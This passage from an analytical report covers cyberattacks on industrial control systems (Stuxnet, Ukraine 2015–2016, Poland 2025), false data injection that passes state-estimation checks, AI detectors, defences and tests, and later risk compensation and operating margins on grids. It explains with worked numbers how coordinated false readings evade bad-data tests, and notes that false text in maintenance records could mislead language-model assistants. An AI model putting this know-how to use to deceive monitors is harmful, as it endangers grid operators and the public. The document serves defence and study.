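The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010. It attacked centrifuges that enriched uranium gas by spinning it at high speed at Natanz in Iran. Ralph Langner, a German security consultant who analysed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and played them back in a loop while it interfered with the machines. Operators' screens showed normal operation, and the plant's control program received the same false readings. Outside analysts estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

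An AI tool that received those readings would have missed the damage too. A vibration sensor with its own wiring and display might have revealed it. Real readings almost never repeat exactly for 21 seconds, so software could also have looked for the loop, though that check works only against crude forgeries.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On December 23, 2015, attackers broke into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and remotely opened circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. CyOTE, a US programme on the security of industrial systems, reports in its *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) that the attack affected over 50 substations. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers.

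The operators watched the breakers open, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. But the attackers had taken over the operators' workstations and locked them out, as SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) explains. The attackers then wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working screens. At one or more companies, they also scheduled the backup power supplies to switch off.

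One company's call centre received thousands of fake calls. SANS and E-ISAC came to think that the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers, though the calls had at first looked like an attempt to stop customers from telling operators how far the outage had spread. "They sort of blinded them in every way possible," an analyst who worked on an early SANS report told Insurance Journal (2016).

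SANS and E-ISAC conclude that the attackers caused the outage by operating the breakers, and that the operators' loss of view only delayed the repair. Staff restored power within one to six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The computers took months to recover, and all three companies were still operating under constraints when CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) appeared two months after the attack. CISA's account rests mainly on interviews, because the US team could not independently review the technical evidence, but several organisations gave consistent reports.

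In the next attack, on December 17, 2016, malware opened breakers at a transmission substation in Kyiv. The city lost about 200 megawatts of supply for roughly an hour. *Anatomy of an attack* (2018) calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what the malware could have done.

In a later reassessment, the security company Dragos reported that the attackers had also tried, but failed, to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. Dragos thinks the blackout was meant to be only the first step towards physical destruction. If so, the quick manual recovery that worked in 2015 could have been dangerous in 2016, because crews would have been reconnecting lines with no view of the grid and no working protection.

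### Poland, December 2025

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and cold weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national incident response team, the attackers damaged the controllers linking the farms to the grid companies. The farms kept generating, but the companies could no longer monitor or control them. At the heat plant, security software blocked malware designed to erase the plant's data, although suspicious activity there had begun months earlier.

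A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. But CERT Polska reports that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 of the attacked wind and solar farms had stopped generating. The minister's figure is close to the number of people who relied on the large plant for heat, so the greater danger was probably to heating in freezing weather.

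The case most relevant to operators' understanding became public only in August 2026. A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came under attack on the same morning. Its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at about 7:00. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), maintenance was under way, so the staff assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

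The staff saw the plant's state correctly but were wrong about what had caused it. They still recovered quickly. They began restoring the controllers from backups of the control programs at about 7:30, and no customer lost heat or electricity. But the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10, so they might have been able to undo the repairs. Resetting the controllers also erased logs that investigators later needed.

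An AI adviser might not have diagnosed the attack sooner. One that chose from a list of ordinary faults, like the adviser in the formaldehyde experiment, could have reinforced the staff's mistake. A tool that compared reports from many sites might have done better, because it was the coincidence that made CERT Polska suspicious. That comparison would depend on plants reporting failures they can't explain, and The Record notes that European Union rules require less than this.

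CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote most of one of the scripts the attackers used to destroy data.

### False readings that agree with one another

Nobody in Ukraine or Poland needed to deceive a state estimator. But Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that it is possible in principle. They used the simplified DC model of a grid, in which the relation between readings and state is linear:

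z = Hx + e

The symbols mean what they did before, except that a table of numbers, H, replaces the function h. H depends on the grid's layout and the properties of its lines. The usual test for bad data uses the residuals, z − Hx̂, where x̂ is the estimated state.

Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. If a equals Hc for some list of numbers c, the false amounts are exactly what the meters would show if the state had changed by c. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the residuals become

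(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

These are the same residuals as before. If the true readings passed the test, the false ones will pass too, however large c is.

For example, three meters on one line might read 100, 101 and 102 megawatts, each with a standard deviation of 2. J, the sum used in the bad-data test, should normally stay below 5.99 for three meters and below 7.81 for four.

| Situation | Readings (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residuals (MW) | J |
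|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 100, 101, 102 | 101 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| One reading raised by 40 | 100, 101, 142 | 114.3 | −14.3, −13.3, 27.7 | 287 |
| All three raised by 40 | 140, 141, 142 | 141 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| All three raised by 40, plus an honest fourth meter | 140, 141, 142, 101 | 131 | 9, 10, 11, −30 | 300.5 |

The test easily catches one false reading, but if all three readings change together, the estimate is wrong by 40 megawatts and the residuals stay the same.

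In a real network, an attacker would also have to change the readings on neighbouring equipment, or power would seem to appear from nowhere. Liu and colleagues simulated a 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, and in most cases an attacker needed only 10 of them to put a chosen error into one part of the estimated state.

The attack is much harder in practice than in the proof. In the journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that the attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes often and which normally only control centres have. The attacker also has to alter readings from protected sites. Most estimators use the full AC equations, so false readings designed for the simplified model would fit less well, especially on large grids. Experienced operators might also notice something odd. Even so, the proof shows that small residuals are not evidence that nobody has tampered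 with the data.

### Learned estimators and detectors

A learned estimator has the same problem as the classical one. If the false readings are exactly what the meters would show in some other possible state, neither estimator can distinguish that state from the real one using only those readings, so it needs extra information.

A machine learning model trained on years of data has learned which states are common, so it might flag a reading of 141 megawatts on a line that has never carried more than 110 on a mild Sunday night. The classical test would not flag it, because it checks only whether the readings agree with one another.

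This protection is weakest where operators most need it. Real emergencies are unusual, so a detector that flags unusual states may raise an alarm about true readings during a storm. A learned estimator may also pull its estimate back towards a normal state. An attacker who knows the detector's normal range can choose false readings within it. The attacker could no longer show an absurd flow, but could still hide an overload behind ordinary-looking numbers.

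There is little public evidence on how often these detectors succeed. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that Saman Zonouz's laboratory there has combined AI with detailed knowledge of grid operations to detect attacks in near real time, and has tricked AI systems with false data in several studies. The article gives no success rates for the attacks or the defences, and no information on whether the simulated attackers knew how the detectors worked.

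That last detail matters more than the headline accuracy. The classical test is very good at finding broken meters, so it would score well in a trial with random errors, but it can fail completely against attackers who know the grid model. A learned detector could similarly do much better on attacks like those in its training data than against someone who can test attacks on a copy of it. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI systems that plan and act in several steps. They found that power systems and the three other fields they examined all lacked field-specific safety guarantees that cover deliberate attacks.

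False alarms also limit detectors. A detector that checks the grid every five minutes and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks would raise about two false alarms a week. Staff would learn to doubt it, as RC West's staff learned to doubt their own warnings before the Wyoming blackout.

Language-model assistants give attackers another way to influence what operators see, because these assistants process text as well as meter readings. A false statement in a maintenance record could mislead an assistant even if every measurement was correct.

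### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to protect some meters so that an attacker can't alter them. In the simplified model, no hidden shift is possible if the protected meters alone are enough to determine the whole state. This is expensive because a 300-bus grid has 299 unknown angles and so needs at least 299 protected meters, more than a quarter of the 1,122 in the simulation. A company could protect fewer and still make an attack harder, but some false readings would remain undetectable.

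The software must also be able to identify which meters are trustworthy. In the last row of the table, the uncompromised fourth meter raises J to 300.5, so the test detects a problem. But that meter has the largest residual, so the usual procedure would discard it. J would then fall back to 0.5, and the log would wrongly record that a faulty meter had been removed.

A rule against discarding readings from protected meters would fix this, because the software would reject the three false readings instead. But if the protected meter broke, the software would reject three good readings. It seems safer for the software to stop and ask someone to check.

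Independent physical measurements help for the same reason. They can come from a separately wired sensor, a neighbouring company's meter or a field worker reading a gauge. Operators can also make a small, safe change and check whether the readings respond as expected. A replayed recording of normal operation will not respond, but an attacker with a good model of the plant could calculate the expected response and fake it.

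CISA recommends a hardware device that lets data flow out of the control system but not back in, and advises against relying on software settings for this. An awareness tool connected through such a device can read measurements, but an attacker who takes over the tool can't use it to send commands back. The device suits tools that only advise, but it would prevent a tool from restarting a failed data link, as the SEA-IT alarm assistant offers to do. It also doesn't stop false readings from reaching the tool.

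AI can cross-check all these sources faster than a person can. But if the company shows the independent measurements only on the AI tool's screen, an attacker needs to control one display instead of several.

The last defence is staff who can run the equipment without the control system. CISA advises companies to practise plans that assume the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". This exercise is harder than one in which the screens go blank, because operators have to decide which readings and devices they can still trust.

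The number of trained people limits how well this works. Kyivoblenergo, one of the Ukrainian companies, had 30 substations disconnected for three hours. If a crew needs an hour to reach each substation and switch it back on, a company needs ten crews to restore all 30 in three hours, and with three crews it needs ten hours. The US regulators FERC and NERC (2017) followed up an earlier review of utilities' restoration plans because that review had not settled how losing remote monitoring and control would affect those plans.

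Operators running a system by hand also need working protective relays, which attackers in Kyiv targeted without success. They need clean copies of the control programs too, which the smaller Polish plant had. SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to keep these copies secured and offline. Crews cannot take over by hand when a process moves too fast, as happened in the last 24 seconds before the Iberian grid collapsed.

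### Testing whether AI makes deception harder

Incident records don't reliably show whether AI helps, because a successful deception may never appear in them. The attack on the smaller Polish plant was nearly recorded as a contractor's mistake. Measuring how much an attacker has to do to deceive operators would give better evidence.

Testers could try to hide a 40-megawatt overload for ten minutes in an isolated copy of a control room, first against the existing tools and then with the AI added, with the same time and budget for each. They would have full documentation of the detector and a copy to practise on, because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once someone steals the design. If they had to control 10 meters to hide the overload from the existing tools and 60 once the AI was added, the AI would have made that kind of attack harder.

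The comparison has to include attack routes that the AI tool creates. If the testers could take over the tool's server and change the display directly, they would not need to alter any meters. An attacker will take the easiest route available, so the test should compare the least effort an attack requires with the AI tool in place and without it.

Operators should take part in the tests, because an alarm stops an attack only if someone believes it. Some runs would contain false readings, some a real emergency with unusual but true readings, and some an ordinary equipment fault. Testers would record how often crews rejected false data and how often they rejected true data. A tool that doubled how often crews rejected false data could still do harm if it also led them to dismiss a real overload as fake.

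## Are better tools spent on safety or on running closer to limits?

Most of the tests described so far compare operators who run the same system with and without a tool. But a company that buys a better tool may start running the system differently. If it knows more precisely where the limits are, it can load its lines more heavily or run its reactors hotter. This reduces its operating margin, the distance between where it runs the system and the limit beyond which the system is unsafe. Red Eléctrica made this kind of choice when, based on its security assessments, it decided not to replace a missing generator on the morning of the Iberian blackout.

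Researchers have studied similar behaviour in drivers for decades. They call it risk compensation, which means that people respond to a safety improvement by accepting more exposure to the hazard, and so lose part or all of the benefit.

### What drivers do with safer cars

The economist Sam Peltzman studied the first American car safety rules, which dated from 1966 and required seat belts. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) summarizes his 1975 argument that drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. In his theory, a seat belt makes a crash less deadly, so driving fast adds less danger than before and drivers do more of it. The theory doesn't predict how much more. In Peltzman's data, the rules had no effect on the highway death rate, and some of the harm shifted from drivers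 to pedestrians.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people compare the risk they feel with the risk they will accept, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. Under this theory, a safety device makes almost no lasting difference unless it changes how much risk people accept. Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their earlier level within a year. This fits the theory, but also the simpler idea that people drive carefully on unfamiliar roads. Critics add that Wilde never explained how to measure the accepted level of risk, which makes the theory hard to refute.

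The disagreement is about what percentage of a device's expected safety benefit drivers offset. Suppose engineers expect a device to cut deaths from 100 a year to 75, but deaths fall only to 90. Drivers have offset 15 of the 25 lives the device was expected to save, or 60 percent. Peltzman's 1975 result was an offset of about 100 percent, and Wilde predicts nearly that much for most devices.

Later estimates vary widely. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset in American data, but the engineering benefits far outweighed it. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State. About 270 of them switched to a car with airbags, and about as many to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions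 or injuries, and Winston and colleagues suggest that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips. But the study did not measure speed, and its sample included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Engineers had expected early airbags to reduce the chance of injury by about 20 percent, or roughly three accidents in 16, which a study of this size could easily miss.

Another problem is that cautious people are more likely to buy safer cars. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a Munich experiment that avoided this by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cabs with or without antilock brakes. The two groups had different types of crashes but similar crash rates overall. The researchers found that feeling safer made drivers less attentive, and that drivers overestimated their safety in some conditions. Similarly, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of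 Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that changes to Formula One cars and tracks between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, though racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to go faster.

In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman now calls his 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" and says that critics accept that the offset exists but dispute its size. That seems right. The driving studies give good reason to expect some offset from a new safety tool, but they don't provide a percentage that would apply to a control room.

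### Why organisations do it too

David Woods, who studies how people work with complex technology, describes a version of this for whole organisations. The "law of stretched systems" holds that "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity", so organisations soon use an improvement to make work faster and more intense. In support, *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) quotes a review of military technology in the Gulf War. Designers had meant much of the equipment to make operators' jobs easier, but commanders used it to demand more from them. Woods lists tighter coupling between parts of the system as a usual side effect, which would make Perrow's problem worse.

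Woods's "law" generalises from observational studies. It doesn't specify how much of an improvement an organisation will use up or how quickly, so it would be hard to prove wrong. Drivers take more risk because they feel safer or want to arrive sooner, but the law identifies a different cause. A grid operator on shift gains little from a heavily loaded line. The pressure to load it comes from managers, customers and regulators who want more output from the same equipment.

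This difference has two consequences. The people who decide to use the margin may impose the risk on others, as Peltzman's drivers did on pedestrians. A grid company can save money by loading a line more heavily, while its neighbours share the danger of a blackout. But companies write down their operating limits, so outsiders can measure and regulate them more easily than a driver's speed.

### The same routine risk with less room for surprises

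Suppose a chemical reactor must stay below 200°C. Its temperature has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and the plant keeps the average at 188°C, three standard deviations below the limit. If the temperature is normally distributed, the chance that it is above the limit at any given moment is 0.13 percent.

A better tool then shows operators each drift sooner. They correct it earlier, and the standard deviation falls to 2 degrees. The plant can now raise the average to 194 and still be three standard deviations below the limit. The table compares this choice with keeping some or all of the improvement as margin:

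| Operation | Chance of being over the limit in normal running | Same, after a sudden 8-degree rise | Same, if the plant loses the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188°C, no tool | 0.13% | 16% | – |
| 188°C, with tool | about one in a billion | 2% | 0.13% |
| 191°C, with tool | 0.0003% | 31% | 1.2% |
| 194°C, with tool | 0.13% | 84% | 6.7% |

A sudden rise of 8 degrees takes the average to 196 in the plant without the tool, but to 202, above the limit, in the plant running at 194 degrees with it. A manager who looked only at normal running would see no difference between the two. The tool has reduced the everyday variation but not the size of the sudden disturbance.

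Losing the tool is also more serious at 194 degrees, because the standard deviation returns to 4 while the average is only 6 degrees from the limit. If the tool were unavailable 1 percent of the time and the plant did not lower the temperature, the overall chance of exceeding the limit would rise from 0.13 to 0.20 percent. Operators can respond by lowering the temperature, but only if they know the tool has failed.

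The crew also has less time. If the cooling fails and the temperature climbs by 2 degrees a minute, the average takes six minutes to reach the limit from 188 but only three from 194. The tool would have to shorten diagnosis by three minutes to make up for the higher temperature.

### Advanced process control

Vendors of advanced process control openly market it as a way to run closer to limits. Their software uses a model of a plant to predict how its temperatures, pressures and flows will change, and adjusts several controls together. This is more than an awareness tool does, but the economics are the same. Engineers call the approach "squeeze and shift" because it reduces variation and then moves the average towards the limit. In the reactor example, most of the profit would come from the move to 194 degrees. A plant that justifies the purchase by that profit has decided, before installing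 the software, to use the margin.

Many of these systems also include an optimiser that looks for the most profitable operating point. If the optimiser uses linear equations, that point usually lies at a corner where several limits meet. With five flows to adjust, the plant may end up at five limits at once. One disturbance could then push it past more than one of them, and correcting one violation might worsen another.

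However, many of the limits concern product quality or equipment capacity. A refinery loses money if its petrol is even slightly better than the specification requires, and if the petrol falls short, the refinery has to reprocess the batch. Plants also normally have separate equipment that shuts them down before they reach a dangerous limit. Advanced process control is therefore strong evidence that companies use better tools to run closer to limits, but weaker evidence that this causes more accidents.

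### Power line ratings that follow the weather

A power line's rating is the most power it can carry without getting hot enough to sag dangerously. Utilities traditionally used fixed ratings based on cautious assumptions about the weather. If we ignore sunlight and assume that a line loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the air, then

maximum current ∝ √(maximum line temperature − air temperature)

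Suppose a power line is allowed to reach 100°C and is rated at 500 megawatts for an air temperature of 40°C. On a 20°C day, it could carry 500 × √(80/60) = 577 megawatts, about 15 percent more. Wind cools the line further, so a rating that also accounts for wind can be higher still.

In *On the Road to Increased Transmission* (2024), an NREL analyst uses a 5 or 10 percent increase in transmission capacity as an illustration. In a federally funded trial in the early 2010s, the Texas utility Oncor measured an average gain of around 10 percent over ratings that were already adjusted for air temperature. *Software-based initiative could unlock up to 20% more bulk capacity* (Martucci, 2026) reports a higher forecast from OATI, the vendor that built California ISO's outage tool. OATI forecasts that a package of live ratings, coordination between regions and AI-enhanced dispatch could unlock up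 to 20 percent more capacity. It was seeking federal money for the package.

US regulators have encouraged this use of better information. FERC's Order No. 881, issued in December 2021, requires utilities to adjust line ratings for air temperature, instead of using fixed ratings, when they offer near-term transmission service, as RTO Insider reports in *FERC Orders End to Static Transmission Line Ratings*. In *Implementation of Dynamic Line Ratings* (2024), FERC considered requiring the ratings to reflect sunshine and wind forecasts too. Its chairman at the time, Willie Phillips, said the agency wanted to "wring efficiencies out of the grid". Electric cooperatives and public power utilities opposed such a requirement, according to NRECA's *Comments on FERC Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024). Live ratings that include sunshine and wind were still voluntary in February 2026, and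 that July FERC's new chairman was considering incentives for such technologies, Howland (2026) reports in *FERC eyes ‘grid-enhancing technology’ incentives*.

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Dynamic Line Rating (DLR)* (2026), some utilities hesitate to adopt dynamic line rating mainly because it runs equipment closer to its margins and may shorten its life.

NREL calls the technology low risk because operators can return to the old rating if a sensor or program fails. The risk is low for the line, but less clearly so for the grid. If the line in the example is carrying 560 megawatts when its sensor fails, it is 60 megawatts over the old rating. The line is no hotter than before, but the operators no longer know its temperature and have to move 60 megawatts elsewhere. That is easy if other lines have room, but it gets harder as the company loads those lines more heavily too, especially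 if one software fault removes all their live ratings at once.

A wrong forecast causes the same problem. If the company plans to send 560 megawatts through the line and the afternoon is hotter than forecast, operators may have to cut the flow at short notice. *Integration of New Technology Considering the Trade-Offs Between Operational Benefits and Risks* examines this problem on two lines on Long Island, New York. It compares the capacity that a more cautious forecast gives up with the last-minute downgrades it avoids, and counts those downgrades as extra work for operators. This comparison is a better way to judge a live rating than its average gain in capacity.

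### Halving the gap between airliners

Aviation regulators deliberately used a safety improvement to let aircraft fly closer together, and they kept measuring the remaining risk. Aircraft above 29,000 feet once had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, because altimeters measure air pressure and become less accurate in thin air. After altimeters and autopilots improved, ICAO allowed a 1,000-foot minimum for aircraft flying between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. The change began over the North Atlantic in 1997 and reached Europe in 2002 and US domestic airspace in 2005. It added six cruising levels, so more aircraft could fly near their most efficient height.

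The safety assessments started from a fixed limit of 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from errors in altimeters and height-keeping equipment. Regional assessments commonly set a total limit of 5 per billion for vertical errors of every kind. Aircraft need approval to use the reduced spacing. Ground stations measure the true height of passing aircraft, because a faulty altimeter system can give the same wrong height to the pilots and, through the transponder, to the controllers.

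Equipment errors have generally stayed within their target. But human mistakes, such as a crew flying at the wrong level, have at times pushed estimates of the total risk above 5 per billion in some regions, including the North Atlantic. Under the old rule, an aircraft 1,000 feet from its assigned height was still 1,000 feet from the next level in use, but now it is on that level. Like the 8-degree rise in the reactor, the mistake is no bigger than before, but there is no longer a margin to absorb it. Conflict alerts and TCAS may still prevent a collision.

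This is the best managed of the three cases. Regulators set an acceptable level of risk before they reduced the gap between aircraft, checked the risk with independent measurements, and required controllers to restore the 2,000-foot gap around any aircraft that loses the equipment needed for the smaller one. Grid companies that load their lines more heavily rarely have a comparable limit on total risk.

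### A model of a grid that drifts towards its limits

A group of American researchers has studied what happens when this process continues for years. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, describe a simulation that combines fast cascades with slow growth. It works roughly like this:

1. Each simulated day, demand rises slightly. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts* (2020), which uses the same model, sets the growth at 2 percent a year.
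2. Some lines fail at random, and the software reschedules the generators, cutting off customers only if necessary.
3. Any line that becomes overloaded may fail too. The software reschedules again until no more lines fail.
4. If there was a blackout, engineers increase the capacity of the lines involved.
5. Companies add generation when the spare capacity gets too small.

When a grid is lightly loaded, it has few blackouts, so engineers upgrade few lines and demand catches up with capacity. As loading rises, blackouts become more frequent and lead to upgrades. The average line loading settles at about 70 percent of capacity. Dobson and colleagues argue that the grid is then near a critical point, the loading at which the risk of a large cascade starts to rise sharply.

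Near that point, the frequency of blackouts falls with size as a power law, and North American records from 1984 to 1998 show a similar pattern. With an exponent of −2, blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 megawatts are ten times rarer than blackouts of 100 to 1,000 megawatts but ten times larger on average. The two groups therefore cut off the same total power, so a company cannot ignore the large ones.

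Dobson and colleagues then simulated better operation by preventing overloads from causing failures whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded. Small failures became less common, but once the grid had readjusted, large ones became more common. Small blackouts had been triggering upgrades, so with fewer of them the grid had less spare capacity to stop a large cascade. Dobson and colleagues compare this with putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up for a larger one.

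This result is uncomfortable for the optimists, because dealing with small overloads is what a good awareness tool would help operators do. But it depends on strong assumptions:

- Power flows follow the DC approximation, so the model can't represent voltage collapse, and it ignores the timing of events.
- Demand grows steadily and the layout of the grid never changes.
- Engineers strengthen lines only after a blackout.
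- The improved operation works only while fewer than ten lines are overloaded.

The assumption about upgrades matters most. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that real engineers also respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, though less strongly. If a tool records every overload it helps prevent, and the company upgrades lines that appear in the record repeatedly, the tool can replace the warning that small blackouts used to give. The model's result becomes more plausible if operators deal with each overload and nobody reviews the record.

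US electricity demand has not grown steadily either. It barely rose for more than a decade after the 2007 paper, until data centres helped push it up again. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* also challenges the theory itself, questioning the use of this kind of self-organising model for blackouts. In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020), Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues note that some simulations produce only very small or very large blackouts, and find that the pattern depends on how much overload lines tolerate and how they fail. Dobson and colleagues leave open how close real grids are to the equilibrium in their model. The model shows how better operation could backfire, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

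### What the gain buys and how to keep some of it

Using an improvement for extra capacity can be reasonable. If the reactor at 194 degrees makes 5 percent more product with the same number of accidents, each tonne carries less risk. On a power grid, extra capacity can prevent an emergency. NREL gives the example of a very cold night when some power stations fail and the lines from other stations are full. A rating that reflects the cold would let those lines carry more power, so people who would have lost their heating might keep it.

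Live ratings also show when a fixed rating is too high. On a 45°C day, the line in the earlier example can safely carry only 500 × √(55/60) = 479 megawatts. An operator using the fixed rating could send 495 megawatts through it and overheat it without knowing. Idaho National Laboratory lists avoiding this risk among the benefits of live ratings. Companies can't use this part of the improvement to increase output, because the live rating is below the fixed one.

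A rule could divide the added capacity between normal use and emergencies. If a line's live rating is 577 megawatts, for example, the company might be allowed to plan for 540 and keep the other 37 for emergencies. Regulators could go further and treat the loss of the rating tool as one of the single failures that an N-1 secure grid must survive. If operators could move 50 megawatts off the line within 30 minutes, the company could load it to 550 but no higher. If a single fault could remove the live ratings of 20 lines, the operators would have to show that they could relieve all 20 within 30 minutes.

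Such a rule would be harder to maintain as demand grew. Demand growth of 2 percent a year would use up a 15 percent gain in capacity in about seven years. Releasing the reserved part would then look like an easy alternative to building a new line, so the rule would need to specify who can release it and on what evidence.

### Before-and-after data

Counting blackouts would take too long to show whether companies use better tools to improve safety or to run closer to limits. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* reports 435 blackouts in 15 years of North American records, an average of 29 a year. If blackouts happened independently, researchers would need about 15 years of data on each side of a change to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent increase in their frequency. For the largest tenth of blackouts, they would need about 150 years on each side.

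Researchers could get an answer much sooner by measuring operating margins. For each line and hour, they could use the best weather data available afterwards to calculate how much more power the line could have carried. They would do the same calculation before and after the company installed the tool, and compare the results with those from similar lines without it.

Suppose the average margin was 100 megawatts on both groups of lines, and the tool should have added 50 by making more capacity available. Three years later, demand has grown, and the margin is 120 megawatts on the lines with the tool and 90 on the others. Without any offset, the lines with the tool would have a margin of 140, so the company has used 20 of the extra 50 megawatts, an offset of 40 percent. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the offset at 60 percent, because it would have included the 10 megawatts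 lost to growth in demand.

The choice of lines matters for the same reason it did in the airbag study. Companies will probably install live ratings first on congested lines, where they most want to use the capacity. Installing the tool in random order across a group of suitable lines would be a fairer test. Idaho National Laboratory reports that Pacific Gas and Electric has put live ratings on more than 1,500 miles of its lines and begun an 18-month trial. A trial of that length could show whether operators immediately load the lines more heavily, but new customers and power stations may take several years to use the extra capacity.

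An average margin could also hide the dangerous hours, so the researchers should separately report the smallest margins and how much power operators would have had to move if the tool had failed at those times. They should also record staffing and postponed maintenance, since a company can use up a safety improvement by cutting staff or delaying maintenance, without putting more power through its lines. A process plant could collect similar data from its existing logs: the average distance from each limit, the size of sudden disturbances, and the number of times the separate shutdown equipment had to act.
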